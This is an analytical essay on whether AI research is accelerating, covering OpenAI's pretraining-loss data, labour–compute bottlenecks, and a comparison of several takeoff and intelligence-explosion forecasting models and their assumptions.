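OpenAI's figures from November 2026 appear to show a much larger acceleration. They concern pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. For every token, the model assigns a probability, p, to the one that actually comes next. Then

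loss = −(average of ln p)

Perplexity is e^loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI tests its models on code from its private codebase. In notes headed *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff say they like this test because models can't have memorised code that isn't public.

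Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5 against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet where the trend changes. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. On these lines, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, more than in the previous three years.

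The exact ratio is sensitive to small errors because the first line is almost flat. If loss had fallen by 0.03 a year before the break, the ratio would be about 5 instead of 7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions one possible source of error, which is that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If its tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and an uncorrected comparison would hide some of the improvement. But that change was made in 2024, so it wouldn't by itself produce a sharp fall in 2026. The test set is also small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

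Loss also doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its models improved greatly over those nearly three years. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training.

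### Why did loss start to fall so quickly?

More computing power lowers loss, but with diminishing returns. Even if every tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by the same amount, making loss fall seven times as fast would take seven times as many tenfold increases a year. For example, if OpenAI's pre-training compute had been growing threefold a year, it would have to grow about 2,200-fold a year instead. More chips alone can't explain the break unless OpenAI had been using less compute for pre-training than it could have and then caught up.

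That may be roughly what happened. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then had unused computing power and a backlog of ideas. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. On METR's fitted lines, loss fell by roughly 0.19 between late 2022 and late 2026, an average of 0.047 a year, which is only about twice the rate before the break. A company that had never stalled could have reached the same point without a sudden acceleration.

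New methods probably account for much of the fall in loss too. Better data can make training far more efficient, as the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment showed on tiny models, and a lab can put years of such improvements into a single training run. But that doesn't tell us whether people or agents discovered the methods.

The timing suggests that agents didn't cause the original break. It came in February, when OpenAI's agents still worked fewer total hours than its researchers, and much of the research behind Spud must have happened in 2024 and 2025. Automation is a more plausible cause of the later part of the fall, since OpenAI's researchers said Codex had helped with key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish figures that would help tell these explanations apart, including how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research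 spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

### Does the gap come from a bottleneck?

OpenAI's overall capability scores haven't followed its loss. Two capability indexes show no break in OpenAI's trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a research note on December 5, METR tentatively suggested that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Earlier models may have improved mainly by reasoning at length, which loss doesn't capture, while the latest ones improved more at prediction. OpenAI's restrictions on reinforcement learning in July and August may also have held back capability without affecting loss.

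A bottleneck would produce this kind of gap, with code and agent hours growing several times faster than capability, but so would an ordinary division of work with no ceiling on the speedup. In Kwa's calculation, eight times the code becomes 2.8 times the research per person, because code is only part of a researcher's work. That becomes 1.8 times the overall pace, because labour is only part of what a lab needs. Both formulas use an elasticity of 1, so neither imposes a ceiling.

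Data on how researchers spend their time would be more revealing. If coding used to take half of it, Kwa's model implies that coding would still take half at σ = 1, but only 17 percent at σ = 0.5 and 3.5 percent at σ = 0.3. Kwa considers 3.5 percent implausibly low for Anthropic, but the company hasn't published the actual share. Chan and colleagues list researchers' time among the things companies should track.

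METR's estimate can also be compared with the ceilings for a fixed supply of chips. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before and 80 percent of the increase comes from AI, AI alone accounts for a speedup of about 1.7. Suppose that compute and labour matter equally, and that compute has otherwise grown as before:

| σ between labour and compute | Ceiling on the speedup | Increase in labour needed for 1.7x |
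| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 2 | About 6 times |
| 0.7 | 5 | About 3.5 times |
| 1 | None | About 3 times |

Kwa's mid-year estimate of 2.5 times the research per person is closest to the last two rows, but it is too rough to show which of them fits better. If the speedup were only 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, even σ = 0.3 would be possible. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning training, AI's contribution could be below all of these ceilings.

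Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts METR's figure and concludes that it rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but not a compute shortage that becomes serious later. METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how closely METR looked at compute.

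The loss data are weaker evidence against a low cap, despite the much larger number. A sevenfold research speedup would exceed a cap of 2 or even 5, but those caps limit how quickly a lab makes discoveries with a given supply of chips, not how many old discoveries it can put into one model. If OpenAI had two years of unused ideas and spare computing power, its loss could fall very quickly while new research continued at an ordinary pace. Such a backlog would eventually run out, so if loss keeps falling this fast through 2027 without a matching increase in computing power, a low cap will be much harder to defend.

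## How do forecasting models represent the slow steps, and how much do these lower the predicted speedups?

No lab has ever had a thousand times today's research labour, so forecasters have to estimate how much slow experiments and scarce judgement would limit its speed. Some models have a separate input for each slow step, while others cover several steps with one guess about the speedup. Every model leaves something out. Depending on these choices, AI software might improve about twice as fast as it does now or hundreds of times as fast.

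Many of these models forecast only software progress and hold the chips fixed, so their speedups look larger than they would for AI as a whole. Suppose half of recent progress came from software and half from more computing power. If software then improves five times as fast while computing power grows as before, AI as a whole progresses three times as fast.

### Automating research one task at a time

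Tom Davidson built an influential early model in 2023. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which sets out the model's main lessons, describes AI improving continuously as developers use more training compute and find better algorithms. The model divides software research and chip research into many tasks, which AI takes over as effective compute grows. An important input is the gap between AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. The model combines the tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, so the tasks not yet automated hold back the rest.

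Early automation therefore helps little. Even if researchers can move freely to the remaining tasks, automating the first 20 percent of tasks can multiply research labour by at most 1.6 at σ = 0.5, and by at most 1.25 if the tasks can't replace one another at all. The human bottleneck disappears once AI can do every task, so its total effect depends on how long the last tasks take to automate. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, going from 20 to 100 percent automation would take one year if it requires ten times as much effective compute, and four years if it requires ten thousand times as much.

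With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2040. But computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating the model with newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This update doesn't change how strongly the slow tasks limit progress in the model.

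*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, extends the task approach to the whole economy. In the model, AI automates work, the extra output pays for more chips and research, and better chips and software automate more work. With its median settings, the model predicts AGI in 2034.

GATE represents slow construction with adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand computing or other capital quickly. For example, a data centre might cost $10 billion to build in three years and $15 billion to build in one. Investors would then spread out their spending, even if they expected AI to earn a lot. A model of software alone can't show this effect, because it takes the supply of chips as given.

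Epoch AI's documentation describes optional additions to GATE for uncertainty among investors, limits on workers changing jobs, and R&D benefits that spill over to others. The limits on changing jobs could matter a great deal, since the ceiling on output is much lower when people can't switch to the tasks that aren't automated. GATE's main results concern economic growth and investment, so they don't translate into a single speedup for an AI lab.

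### A speedup for each milestone

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind the *AI 2027* scenario, took a more direct approach. They listed four milestones and estimated how much faster AI software would improve at each one than if people worked without AI. They also estimated how long people alone would need to get to the next milestone:

| Milestone | Speedup of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
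| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence in every cognitive task | 2,000 | – |

The two estimates together give a date. Four years of human work would take about ten months at a speedup of 5, and about two months at a speedup of 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation raises the speedup gradually from one level to the next. It also allows a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The first step takes a median of about four months, and the whole sequence takes about a year.

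All the bottlenecks are inside the speedups. A superhuman coder would do the coding perhaps 100 times as fast, but the lab would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Amdahl's law turns a hundredfold step speedup into a fivefold overall one if coding takes about 81 percent of the time, well above the half in Kwa's example. Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't assume anything like that. They asked how a lab could use nearly free coding to get more out of its chips:

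| Effect of nearly free coding | Estimated factor |
| --- | --- |
| Giving the most valuable project all the chips for a while | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less computing on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that copies of one model share | 0.8 to 1 |

Today a lab gains little by giving one team all its chips, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding takes almost no time, the team can start its next experiment as soon as the last one ends.

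Multiplying the factors gives 5.8, with a 90 percent range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 5.8 to 5. The product would be 1.9 if every factor were at the bottom of its range and 18 if every factor were at the top. The last factor might also change. In an essay for Epoch AI, Trammell suggests that developers could make AI copies more varied than a human team of the same size, although today's copies are much less varied.

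For the superhuman researcher, the same method gave a speedup of 417, which felt too high to Kokotajlo and Lifland. Two other methods, based on surveys of researchers, gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. They kept the first method's estimate of 5 for the superhuman coder, though they acknowledge that the method's implausible result for the researcher is a reason to think 5 is also too high.

Multiplying several guesses can produce a huge number. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on the scenario, works out what a speedup of 2,500 might take. AI could choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 1/25 as much computing per experiment. The commentary calls any one of these a remarkable achievement. If each of these four factors were half as large, the speedup would be about 156. The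 gains may also overlap, since an AI that chooses better experiments has probably already skipped many that bugs or bad design would have wasted.

The survey method is easier to check. Kokotajlo and Lifland first supposed that everyone at the lab works 30 times as fast, which leaves a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of work. They had asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60 percent of their normal speed. Because researchers at leading labs probably depend more on compute, Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent, then extrapolated to 22 percent for a thirtieth of the compute. Working 30 times as fast at 22 percent of the normal progress per hour gives a speedup of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best,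 then reduced the result to account for a lack of diversity.

Even if that survey answer about losing compute is exactly right, it isn't enough to predict what happens when labour grows enormously. Losing nine tenths of the chips cuts research to 40 percent of its normal speed if σ is 1 and compute's share is about 0.4, but also if σ is 0.5 and compute's share is about 0.17. With 30 times the labour, the two versions still give similar speedups, about 8 and 5. With 900 times the labour, the first gives about 60 and the second just under 6.

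### Coding, chips and taste

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, published a more detailed model in December 2025. It simulates AI research in steps instead of assigning a speedup to each milestone.

The first step combines people and agents across many coding tasks. The tasks are poor substitutes (σ is about one third), so a task that agents can't do still holds the others back. The next step allows for the difficulty of working in parallel. A hundred times as much coding labour counts as only ten times as much. The model then combines this labour with experimental compute, using the constant-elasticity formula with σ at about 0.87, and calls the result experiment throughput. Finally,

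research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software = research effort / S^β

where S is the quality of the software and β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find.

In the formula, taste is separate from the part that depends on chips. Adding coding labour eventually stops helping because the lab runs out of compute for experiments. But doubling taste makes every experiment twice as valuable, which doubles research effort on the same chips. In the original settings, the best researchers have 3.7 times the taste of a typical one, so raising everyone to the level of the best would multiply research effort by 3.7. AI with better taste than any person could raise it further.

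The effect of unlimited coding labour on the speed of research is very uncertain. The model's 90 percent range runs from a 2-fold to a 201-fold speedup. At the high end, automating coding alone could accelerate research enormously, even if AI never learned to choose experiments well.

With median settings, the AI Futures Project's earlier model for *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its new model predicted December 2031. The project estimates that including experimental compute accounts for about one of those five years. About two come from predicting a smaller boost from AI before the milestone, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower growth in chips and staff accounts for another year, and changes to other estimates account for the last. The compute bottleneck was therefore a modest part of the revision, although slower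 growth in chips also limits how many experiments a lab can run.

Progress after the coding milestone depends more on the slow steps. The project calls this milestone the Automated Coder, and a company reaches it when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With Lifland's settings, 26 percent of simulations went from this milestone to superintelligence within a year, and 43 percent within three years. Lifland's own forecasts were higher, at 30 and 60 percent, because the model leaves out two ways around the bottlenecks. AI could help design and produce chips, and a lab with plenty of labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

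Lifland moved the date of the Automated Coder later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, for two main reasons. The model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, which might be too optimistic if labs can't rely on synthetic data. The model might also contain mistakes nobody had found.

By the time of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was that agents had improved faster than expected at long coding tasks. Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks an Automated Coder would have to manage, from three years of human work to one. These changes made the predicted dates earlier without weakening the bottlenecks.

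Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project added a forecast based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated the current speedup at 2x, expected the gain above 1x to double every five months, and assumed the Automated Coder would arrive at a speedup of 20x. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Reaching the full model's median requirement of 32x would take about 25 months.

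The same update began to simulate training runs, because a lab has to train a new model before it benefits from most software improvements. This made the predicted acceleration somewhat slower and reduced the chance of a very fast one. One of the project's three forecasters also added an allowance for unknown steps that have to happen in sequence. In a quarter of this forecaster's simulations, getting from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task takes at least six months, even if the equations give a shorter time.

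### A simpler model with a permanent human bottleneck

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. Kwa, who built it, made the human bottleneck stricter. Agents approach full automation but never reach it, and the tasks can't replace one another at all. In his model,

growth rate of software = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

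Here L is human labour, f is the automated share of tasks, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ describe how much adding labour and compute helps. The term L/(1 − f) is Amdahl's law, because people can concentrate on the tasks that agents can't do, and the agents are fast enough that they never delay the work.

Kwa assumes that labour matters much less than compute. If α is 0.2, a typical value in his range, automating 99 percent of the tasks multiplies each person's effective labour by 100 but speeds up research by a factor of only about 2.5. Research output still rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035 in most of his simulations, and much of that comes from more compute. His growth rates imply roughly a thousandfold increase in compute by then, which multiplies research output by about 126 if ζ is 0.7.

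The share of labour has little effect on the date of 99 percent automation because labour and compute are both growing quickly. The date depends mostly on how fast improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI has to become to take over the next tasks. Progress can therefore be very fast even with a strict limit on labour, as long as the supply of chips keeps growing. If chip growth stopped, the speedup under the same limit would be much smaller.

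Labour and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1 in this model, so neither can cap progress by itself. METR's note defends this assumption partly by arguing that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold during the forecast. That is reasonable for a forecast in which the supply of chips keeps growing, but it is less useful for predicting what a sudden large increase in AI researchers could do with the chips a lab already has.

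### Starting from full automation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) begin with a scenario in which a company has replaced every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The supply of chips is constant, and nobody pauses the work to understand a result, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk.

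Davidson and Houlden estimate how much this would speed up software progress at first. In their basic calculation, labour and compute matter equally and σ is 1. Thinking 30 times as fast then speeds up research by a factor of the square root of 30, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by a factor of only about 2.8, because they get in one another's way. Together these make software progress about 15 times as fast.

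Surveys of researchers suggested speedups of 10, 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. After the initial jump, the pace can rise because better software supplies more research labour, or fall because further improvements get harder to find and software eventually approaches a physical limit.

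Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) names fixed computing power and the time needed to train new models as the two major obstacles to such an explosion, but predicts that better algorithms will ease both.

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Their results count years of AI progress at recent rates:

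| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the first column to 60 and 20 percent and warn against trusting the exact figures.

These results depend heavily on the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software, so software must improve six times as fast on average to fit three years of overall progress into one, and 20 times as fast to fit in ten. They gave every doubling of the initial speedup between 2 and 32 the same probability, which puts about 60 percent of the initial speedups above 6 and 17 percent above 20. The shares of simulations that fit three and ten years of progress into one are almost the same, at 57 and 18 percent. Feedback from better AI speeds up some simulations a lot, but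 others slow down, and the two effects nearly cancel over one year.

Much stronger bottlenecks would therefore change the headline result a lot. If the initial speedup is 2 and stays constant, software alone brings one ordinary year of AI progress per year. A speedup of 8 brings four years of progress, and a speedup of 32 brings sixteen.

The time needed to train new models makes little difference in these simulations. The chances are 57 and 19 percent with retraining included, compared with 56 and 17 percent in the matching runs without it. The simulated labs lengthen their training runs again when progress slows, which softens the slowdown and keeps the chances from falling. In another variant, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 percent there, but Davidson and Houlden also gave this variant more room for improvement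 and better returns to research, so the gradual start isn't the only cause.

### What each model includes

The models can give similar speedups for different reasons. In this table, "no separate input" means that the model may cover the step indirectly, but a user can't slow that step alone.

| Model | Human tasks | Experimental compute | Runtime | Data | Decisions | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
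| Davidson (2023) | Automated gradually, σ below 1 | Separate input | No separate input, but a penalty for parallel work | No separate input | No separate input | Includes chip research and spending |
| GATE | Automated gradually across the economy | Part of computing investment | No separate input | No separate input | Investment choices only | Chip research, with costs for fast expansion |
| AI 2027 | Inside each speedup | Inside each speedup | Inside each speedup | Partly in the time people alone would need | Research choices inside each speedup | Held fixed |
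| AI Futures Model | Coding and taste separate | Separate input, σ about 0.87 | Training runs, since 2026 | Improves along with algorithms | Research taste only | Grows on a set path, without AI's help |
| METR | Never fully automated, σ = 0 | Separate input, σ = 1 | No separate input | No separate input | No separate input | Grows on a set path |
| Davidson and Houlden | Fully automated from the start | Held fixed, σ = 1 | Retraining in one variant | Part of software | Assumed away | Held fixed |

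Company decisions are the least developed part of these models. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are explicitly for a world where AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude pauses like OpenAI's in 2026. A pause could matter even in a very fast lab. If software improves eight times as fast as today but the lab pauses for a quarter of the year, its average speedup falls to 6, barely enough for three years of progress in one.

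A lack of trust in the agents might also slow the automation itself. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thinks AI's judgement and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) could become the bottleneck for an Automated Coder. Today's estimates of how much agents help already include the time people lose to unreliable agents. But if reliability improves more slowly than technical skill, extending today's trend will give too early a date for the Automated Coder.

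Data has no fully separate role in any of the six models, even though evidence suggests it may account for a large share of software progress. A forecaster who expects data work to become a serious bottleneck has to lower the returns to research or adjust the answer by hand, as Lifland did.

### Forecasts without these equations

Some forecasters don't represent the slow steps at all. In a 2025 pilot survey, experts gave a 20 percent chance that the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 8 percent.

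These much lower figures can be consistent with Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent, which applies only after AI has fully automated the research. If we ignore the possibility that progress triples without full automation, someone who accepts the 60 percent and sees a one-in-three chance of full automation early enough to matter by 2029 would arrive at the experts' 20 percent. Someone who puts that chance at about 13 percent would arrive at the superforecasters' 8 percent. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether its participants expected strong bottlenecks or just later automation.

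Bengio and colleagues also relied on work by forecasters and the OECD, and gave a range of outcomes for 2030: progress could slow or stop because of shortages of resources such as data or energy, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. This range covers most of the disagreement between the models, but doesn't indicate which outcome is most likely.

Ege Erdil, who initiated the GATE project, gave two relevant forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil estimated about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts are consistent if AI might soon take over its own research but will probably leave some important work to people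 for many years.

In 2025 Erdil and Barnett also doubted that a software intelligence explosion would improve algorithms more than about tenfold. Davidson and Houlden expect it to continue for at least several successive tenfold improvements. This disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the date of full automation.

### Which assumption makes the most difference?

Predicted dates often depend most on assumptions about how quickly AI learns to do the work. METR's note reports that changing one parameter in the original AI Futures Model can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, even if the assumptions about chips and waiting times stay the same. The parameter describes whether each doubling in the length of tasks that agents can do is easier than the last.

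For the speedup once AI can do the work, σ between labour and compute matters most. Davidson and Houlden's AI workforce makes this easy to see. Their 900-fold increase in labour is worth about 231-fold after the penalty for working in parallel. If labour and compute start out equally important, the constant-elasticity formula gives these results for the same workforce on the same chips:

| σ between labour and compute | Initial speedup of software progress | Years of overall AI progress in one year at that pace |
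| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.87 | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 15.2 | 7.6 |

The third row uses the AI Futures Model's median σ, and the last row is Davidson and Houlden's basic calculation. Their range of 2 to 32 for the initial speedup includes every result in the table, so it allows for quite strong bottlenecks, though their median of 8 corresponds to a σ of about 0.85. Reaching three years of progress in one year requires a σ of about 0.79. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ range from about zero to 2.6, so the purchasing data don't show whether σ for AI research is above or below 0.79.

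Better research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, can make the speedup large even if σ is low. At σ = 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double the pace. But in the AI Futures Model, taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so AI researchers with 3.7 times the taste of the people they replaced would raise the speedup from 2 to 7.4, enough to fit more than three years of progress into one year. Someone who expects a small speedup therefore has to doubt both that labour can replace experiments and that AI can choose much better experiments than people do.

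## Can AI progress keep accelerating while some steps stay slow?

A lab can become much faster without continuing to accelerate. Suppose its software gets twice as good every 12 months, and then agents halve that time. If the agents never improve, the speedup happens only once, and later doublings also take about six months, or somewhat longer as the easy ideas run out. But if every doubling improves the agents enough to shorten the next one, progress keeps accelerating, and the doublings might take six months, then five, then four.

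A one-time speedup can look like continuing acceleration for a while. Epoch AI found that most of its capability measures began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but a new kind of model can speed up progress once without making the next improvement easier to find.

### Returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues describe the feedback with a standard model from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then

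speed of improvement = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The proportional growth rate of A is E^λ / A^β, where λ describes how much extra researchers help and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research labour, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI, or smarter ones. If software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour, E grows in proportion to A, and

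growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, which means that the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu's condition, φ + λ > 1, is equivalent because their φ is 1 − β. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI, using publications in each field as a stand-in for research labour. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals are wide. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

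Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates for the three fields and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. This assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else slows research, such as the waiting times and limits on parallel work that Ord and Trammell describe.

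The 17-month figure also depends on a λ of 1.40, which is strangely high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the speed of progress by about 2.6, even though researchers often duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio r is more reliable than either exponent. If λ were 0.7 and β were also half as large, r would stay at about 1.4, but each doubling would take 87 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration would take 17 doublings, or about 32 months. Although r determines whether progress accelerates, how quickly it does so depends on the gap between λ and β.

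Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true r could differ from these estimates. The estimates measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on how much it takes to run each one. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly. If some software improvements worked only because labs had more chips, r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out progress in post-training and in the tools that agents use. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one.

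### What fixed chips do to r

Ho and Whitfill also considered what happens if experiments need chips that the AI researchers can't supply. They estimated that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research effort at a leading lab and labour for one third. With an elasticity of substitution of 1,

research effort = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

Doubling the labour on the same chips then raises research effort by only 26 percent. This cuts r by two-thirds, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. All the central estimates fall below 1.

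Better software would reverse this loss if it made experiments cheaper as quickly as it makes agents cheaper, but a smaller saving could be enough. Under the formula above, with an r of 1.89, progress can still accelerate if 10 percent better software lets a lab run about 3 percent more experiments. With an r of 1.26, the same improvement would have to let the lab run about 7 percent more.

Even if r is below 1, full automation could bring a large burst of progress. Suppose it initially makes software progress eight times as fast, which is the median in Davidson and Houlden's forecast. If λ is a third of Chan and colleagues' value, each later doubling takes about 1.46 times as long as the one before, and progress falls back to today's pace after five to six doublings. By then, software is about 45 times as good, and the lab has made two years' worth of improvement at today's pace in less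 than one year. During the first few months, this would be hard to distinguish from an explosion.

### Is a better model worth 15 percent more research?

All of this assumes full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask a question that labs could answer earlier, which is how much a slightly better model raises research productivity. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if

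return to research × productivity gain per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. For the last term, they use the historical relationship between scores and computing power, and assume that better algorithms raise scores just as more computing does. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient (a factor of e) then adds 6.5 points, so the productivity gain per point has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

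The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Since then, Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, the 16 points would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

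Nearly every number in this calculation is poorly supported. The fourfold figure comes from the staff survey for Mythos Preview, but the score used in the calculation belongs to a different model. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if it were right, research would be only 2.1 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, or about 5 percent per point.

Other errors could raise the result. The 9 percent is an average over all 16 points, and the latest models may help much more than the early ones. If productivity rose by only a fifth over the first eight points, it must have grown 3.3-fold over the other eight to reach a fourfold gain overall. That would be about 15 percent per point in logarithmic terms, almost exactly the threshold.

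The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, below the 9 percent observed. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort grew tenfold a year while algorithms improved threefold, the threshold would rise to 32 percent.

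The comparison of 9 with 15 suggests that progress isn't yet self-reinforcing, but doesn't firmly establish it. A lab could learn more from trials that compare successive models. Chan and colleagues accept that the threshold hasn't been reached, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

### A growth spurt that stalls

Progress might also feed on itself for a few months and then stop, because AI improves some parts of the software much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two algorithms that a model needs. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each:

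1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose AI can improve only the second algorithm, which initially accounts for 90 percent of the cost. Setting A to 1 at the start makes A₁ equal to 10 and A₂ about 1.1. Suppose also that each doubling of A₂ takes 76 percent as long as the one before, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation:

| Doubling of A₂ | Time it takes | Overall efficiency afterwards | Overall growth per month |
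| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4.5 months | 1.8 | 14% |
| Second | 3.4 months | 3.1 | 17% |
| Third | 2.6 months | 4.7 | 18% |
| Fourth | 2.0 months | 6.4 | 17% |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 7.8 | 14% |
| Sixth | 1.1 months | 8.8 | 11% |

Overall progress accelerates for about ten months and then slows, although the second algorithm improves faster and faster. Efficiency can never exceed 10, because the first algorithm still uses as much compute as it did at the start. This is Amdahl's law applied to compute instead of time. A real acceleration would probably fade sooner, because the AI doing the research depends on overall efficiency, so its own improvement would slow too.

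The stall lasts only until AI learns to improve the first algorithm. If it learns this during the fourth doubling, the spurt might continue without anyone noticing that it had been about to end.

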